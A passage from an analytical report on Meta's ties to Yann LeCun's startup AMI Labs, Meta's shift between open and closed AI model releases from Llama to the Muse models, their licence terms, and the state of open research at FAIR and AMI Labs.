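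The two companies also had close ties. LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla and had advised it for years, LeBrun had senior roles at both companies, and HV Capital and Cathay Innovation had invested in both. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what an unconnected customer would pay for AMI Labs' technology. Nabla may not have been paying at first. The Nabla agreement was already public when LeCun said in January that Meta could be the first client, so either he was speaking loosely or he did not count Nabla as a client.

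### What each side gains

As far as has been disclosed, Meta gets a chance to use AMI Labs' results without paying for the research. That suits Meta, which spent 2025 trying to catch up on LLMs. It had also closed FAIR's robotics group, which LeCun called a strategic mistake in the MIT Technology Review interview. If world models prove useful for robots or glasses, Meta can try to buy them from AMI Labs.

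The arrangement has disadvantages for Meta, though. Meta owns no shares, so it won't profit if AMI Labs becomes valuable. Unless it has a private contract, it also has no right to get the technology before its competitors. Samsung, which makes phones and other consumer devices, is a shareholder and might want the same technology. Meta could have avoided these disadvantages by keeping LeCun's programme or investing in the company, so it presumably thought the risk was small or the research was too far from a product.

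AMI Labs mainly gains the freedom to sell to customers other than Meta, including industrial companies for which Meta had little reason to build a sales force. Independence also helps with governments. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that there was strong demand for a credible frontier AI company that was neither Chinese nor American. A large Meta shareholding would have made it harder to present AMI Labs as such a company, although it did accept money from Nvidia and Bezos. Calling Meta a partner probably also helped LeCun raise money, since it signaled to investors that his former employer still took the research seriously.

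Neither side has much reason to hurry. Meta can't put a model into its glasses before the model exists, and AMI Labs has a billion dollars to spend before it needs revenue. A year without an announced agreement is therefore weak evidence that the relationship has failed. It would be stronger evidence if AMI Labs had a working product and Meta still hadn't bought it.

AMI Labs might also need something from Meta, because LeCun developed JEPA while he worked there. The method is in published papers, so AMI Labs can write its own version unless a patent prevents it. LeWorldModel, for instance, learns from scratch and so does not depend on a model Meta has already trained. Whether AMI Labs can reuse Meta's published code or trained models depends on the licence for each release. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, would let AMI Labs put the code into a product without asking, but under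 a non-commercial licence it would need Meta's permission.

AMI Labs would need Meta's agreement to use material that FAIR never published, such as internal data, unfinished models and records of failed experiments, because no public licence covers it. This material could save AMI Labs months of work.

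## Open models and open research at Meta and AMI Labs

The timing gives little support to the idea that LeCun's departure marked the end of Meta's open models, although he was the company's best-known advocate of openness. There is more evidence of a decline in Meta's open research, which is separate from its release of open models.

### What "open" means

A model has open weights if people can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. Open source is a stricter standard, under which anyone may use, study, change and share the system for any purpose. Open research means publishing the papers and code that explain how a system works. A company can do one without the others, such as releasing a model's weights while saying almost nothing about how it trained the model.

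Meta called Llama open source, but Fortune (2024) reported that many in the open-source community disagreed, mainly because Meta did not disclose the training data and restricted what people could do with the model. From Llama 2 onwards, a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the models. The use policy prohibited military applications, though in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The Llama 4 licence granted no rights to developers based in the European Union. AMI Labs, which is based in Paris, could download the Llama 4 files but would have no right to build on them.

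### LeCun's reasons for openness

LeCun has said that he made open publication a condition of joining Meta in 2013. His main argument for open models is political. He told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that people will get more and more of their information through AI assistants, and that a few companies on the American west coast should not control all of them. He argues that a democracy needs a variety of assistants, just as it needs more than one newspaper, and that open models let others build assistants for their own languages and values. He also argues that research moves faster when outsiders can test and improve it, as they did with PyTorch.

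This argument needs only open weights and a reasonably generous licence, which may be why LeCun was happy to call Llama open source.

The main objection to open models is that a company can't take back a release. Anyone with the weights can remove the safety training by training the model further, and the company can't monitor what they do with it. LeCun used to answer that LLMs gave attackers little they couldn't get from a search engine. That argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, since a model that can complete long software projects can also help someone attack software.

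### Meta's releases from Llama to Muse

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | February 2023 | Weights for approved researchers, non-commercial use only |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open weights, commercial use allowed, with the 700-million-user limit and a use policy |
| Llama 3 to 3.3 | April to December 2024 | Similar, plus a "Built with" label |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Similar, with no rights for developers based in the EU |
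| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed, sold through a paid service |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open weights, Muse Model License |

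Meta loosened at least one of Llama's licence terms over time. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that Llama 2's licence barred developers from using the model's output to improve other AI models, and that Meta narrowed this restriction in Llama 3.1 and Llama 4.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models. He argued that competition was so strong that "open sourcing any given model isn't giving away a massive advantage", according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* He also said open models would be safer, because governments and large institutions would have models similar to those of bad actors, and more computing power. Another reason he gave was that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models.

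A year later, in a letter about "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was only partly a reversal, since he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in a way that made releasing them irresponsible. But he now presented openness as a risk to manage, whereas in the essay he had presented it as the safer choice.

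Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, was closed, but Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported Zuckerberg saying at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models. In July Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as Meta's first paid service of this kind. Meta now had revenue to lose by giving away its best model, which removed one of the reasons Zuckerberg had given in 2024 for releasing models openly.

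Meta resumed its open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) says that more than a year had passed since Meta's last open model, but this is true only of its main language models. FAIR released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter LLM for non-commercial research, in September 2025.

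Muse Glimmer has the most permissive terms of any model in the table. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell the model without asking Meta. But users "won't have access to all the ingredients that went into making it", according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. These include text generated by Meta's closed Muse Spark models, so an outsider could not repeat the training even if they knew the full training method.

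On the same day, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). When Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, Meta still planned to release the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to release those of 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta released the weights of 1.2 on 15 October, three days after launching Muse Wonder, a closed model. It does not appear to have released the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 or Muse Wonder by early December.

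### The terms of Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. In Meta's own tests, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, an American open model from Thinking Machines Lab. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Chinese open models were better at coding. Kimi K3, for example, scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open.

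Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence only as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Published accounts of those terms differ on who has to pay.

| | Riley's account | Lambert's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service | Companies that deploy the model |
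| Revenue threshold | $20 million over 12 months | $20 million a month across the whole business |
| Required label | "Built with Muse Spark Open" | "Built with Muse" |

The thresholds in Riley's and Lambert's accounts differ by a factor of twelve. Under Riley's account, a hosting company with revenue of $60 million a year would need an agreement, but a large retailer that put the model in its shopping app would not, because developers can include the model in their own software without a fee. Under Lambert's account, only the retailer would need one.

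Riley is more likely to be right about the threshold. The licence for Kimi K3 has almost the same rule, and IntuitionLabs says it applies to companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million over any 12 months. Lambert also says such rules are meant to get a share of reselling revenue, which fits a rule aimed at hosting companies.

This rule matters because few people can run the model themselves. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes. Meta ran the model on two Mac Studio computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, far more than an ordinary office machine has. Most users will therefore use a hosting company, and the larger hosting companies have to negotiate with Meta.

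The licence also prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. Lambert says the use policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source" to traditional open-source developers. He says the terms also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on it. The licence allows research and internal business use, and he expects many users to ignore its other terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

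Meta gave the model extra safety training before releasing it, because a downloaded model runs without the filters on Meta's services. Lambert thinks this training lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Meta still recommends that developers add their own safeguards. Meta says the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework, but the full evaluation report was not ready on the day of the release, so outsiders could not use it to object at that point.

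In August, Zuckerberg had also said that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention a review by this board.

### Why Meta keeps its strongest model closed

Wang has said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Bloomberg, cited in Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The October releases fit that policy. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, it had launched the model 71 days earlier and already had two newer ones.

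Zuckerberg's 2024 argument still applies to the older model, Muse Spark Open. Meta gave away little by releasing it, because better Chinese models were already free to download. Muse Wonder was close to the best closed models, and its weights would have been very valuable to competitors. The safety reason for withholding them is harder to assess, because a stronger model can do more harm, but Meta's policy would also be much the same if it cared only about revenue.

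Meta also has reasons to release open models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's August essay as an argument for American open models against foreign ones. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been ahead of the best Western one without that week's American releases. Patience sees a commercial motive and calls the open models a way to reach people on hardware Meta does not control.

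Kitson's article also links the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption may be a reason for releasing Muse Glimmer, but it does not explain Muse Spark Open well, because it does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses.

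### Whether LeCun's departure changed the policy

Zuckerberg's cautious letter came out in July 2025, almost four months before LeCun announced that he was leaving. So the departure can't have caused the change of policy, although it might have made the change easier to carry out. Meta's next major model was closed, but the company then released a large open-weight model under Wang, without LeCun.

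Meta's decision in 2025 to compete directly with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably led to both LeCun's departure and the closed models. That decision took resources from his research and gave Meta more reason to keep its best models to itself. If so, his departure resulted from the change and was a poor guide to what Meta would release next. Nobody outside Meta can know whether he would have persuaded Zuckerberg to open Muse Wonder, but he had little to do with Meta's LLMs by then and had not prevented the letter.

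### Open research at FAIR

The evidence of a decline in open research is stronger, and it predates LeCun's departure. FAIR had already lost many of its researchers through resignations and job cuts. In October 2025 The Information reported that FAIR's papers now had to pass an extra internal review before publication, which angered some researchers. The extra review is the most direct evidence because it affects whether researchers can publish their work, not just how many are available to write papers.

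FAIR kept releasing work during this period, including V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 and the image model DINOv3 in August. Segment Anything 3, which finds and outlines objects in pictures and video, came out on 19 November, the day LeCun confirmed his departure. Baseten, a hosting company, still lists DINOv3 and Segment Anything 3 among Meta's current products, and notes that DINOv3 has its own commercial licence. But researchers would have started all these projects well before the cuts, so the releases are weak evidence of what FAIR could do afterwards. Comparing the number of FAIR papers from 2026 with earlier years would be better evidence, though it would miss a shift from important results to minor ones.

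Meta has also become less open about how it builds its LLMs. With Llama 3.1 in 2024, it published a paper of about 90 pages covering the data, training runs and hardware failures. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta links to a model card and an account of the testing methods and promises a safety evaluation, but offers no comparable paper on the training. Outsiders can run the new model but have less chance of learning how to build one. This matters a good deal for LeCun's argument about scientific progress, but hardly at all for his political argument, since people can still adapt the model.

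### AMI Labs' promise of openness

AMI Labs said in March 2026 that it would publish papers and open-source some of its technology, according to a TechCrunch report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026). Because the commitment to open-source covers only some of its technology, the company could publish its methods and still keep every commercial model closed.

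As of early December, AMI Labs does not appear to have released a model under its own name. LeCun has continued to publish, but his best-known papers don't clearly count towards the company's promise. LeWorldModel, which appeared the same month as the promise, came mainly from researchers at universities, including Mila in Montreal, New York University and Brown. Balestriero, his co-author on the October paper comparing JEPA with LLMs, is a professor at Brown. LeCun would probably have published this kind of work as a professor without AMI Labs. His university and company work aren't entirely separate, though, because he has both jobs and the company can use whatever he learns at the university.

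Other startups in the field face the same question. TechCrunch headlined a September 2026 report "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets". Secrecy is less surprising in a startup than it was at FAIR, which was funded by Meta's advertising revenue and had nothing of its own to sell. AMI Labs' investors paid for technology that competitors don't have. Nabla has a promise of first access to AMI Labs' models, which would be worth little if the startup released the weights to everyone on the same day.

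AMI Labs is still doing basic research, so the lack of a model after only nine months doesn't yet mean it has broken a promise. Papers are a fairer early test because they don't require a finished product. The most useful ones would come from AMI Labs' own staff and include enough code for outsiders to repeat the experiments.
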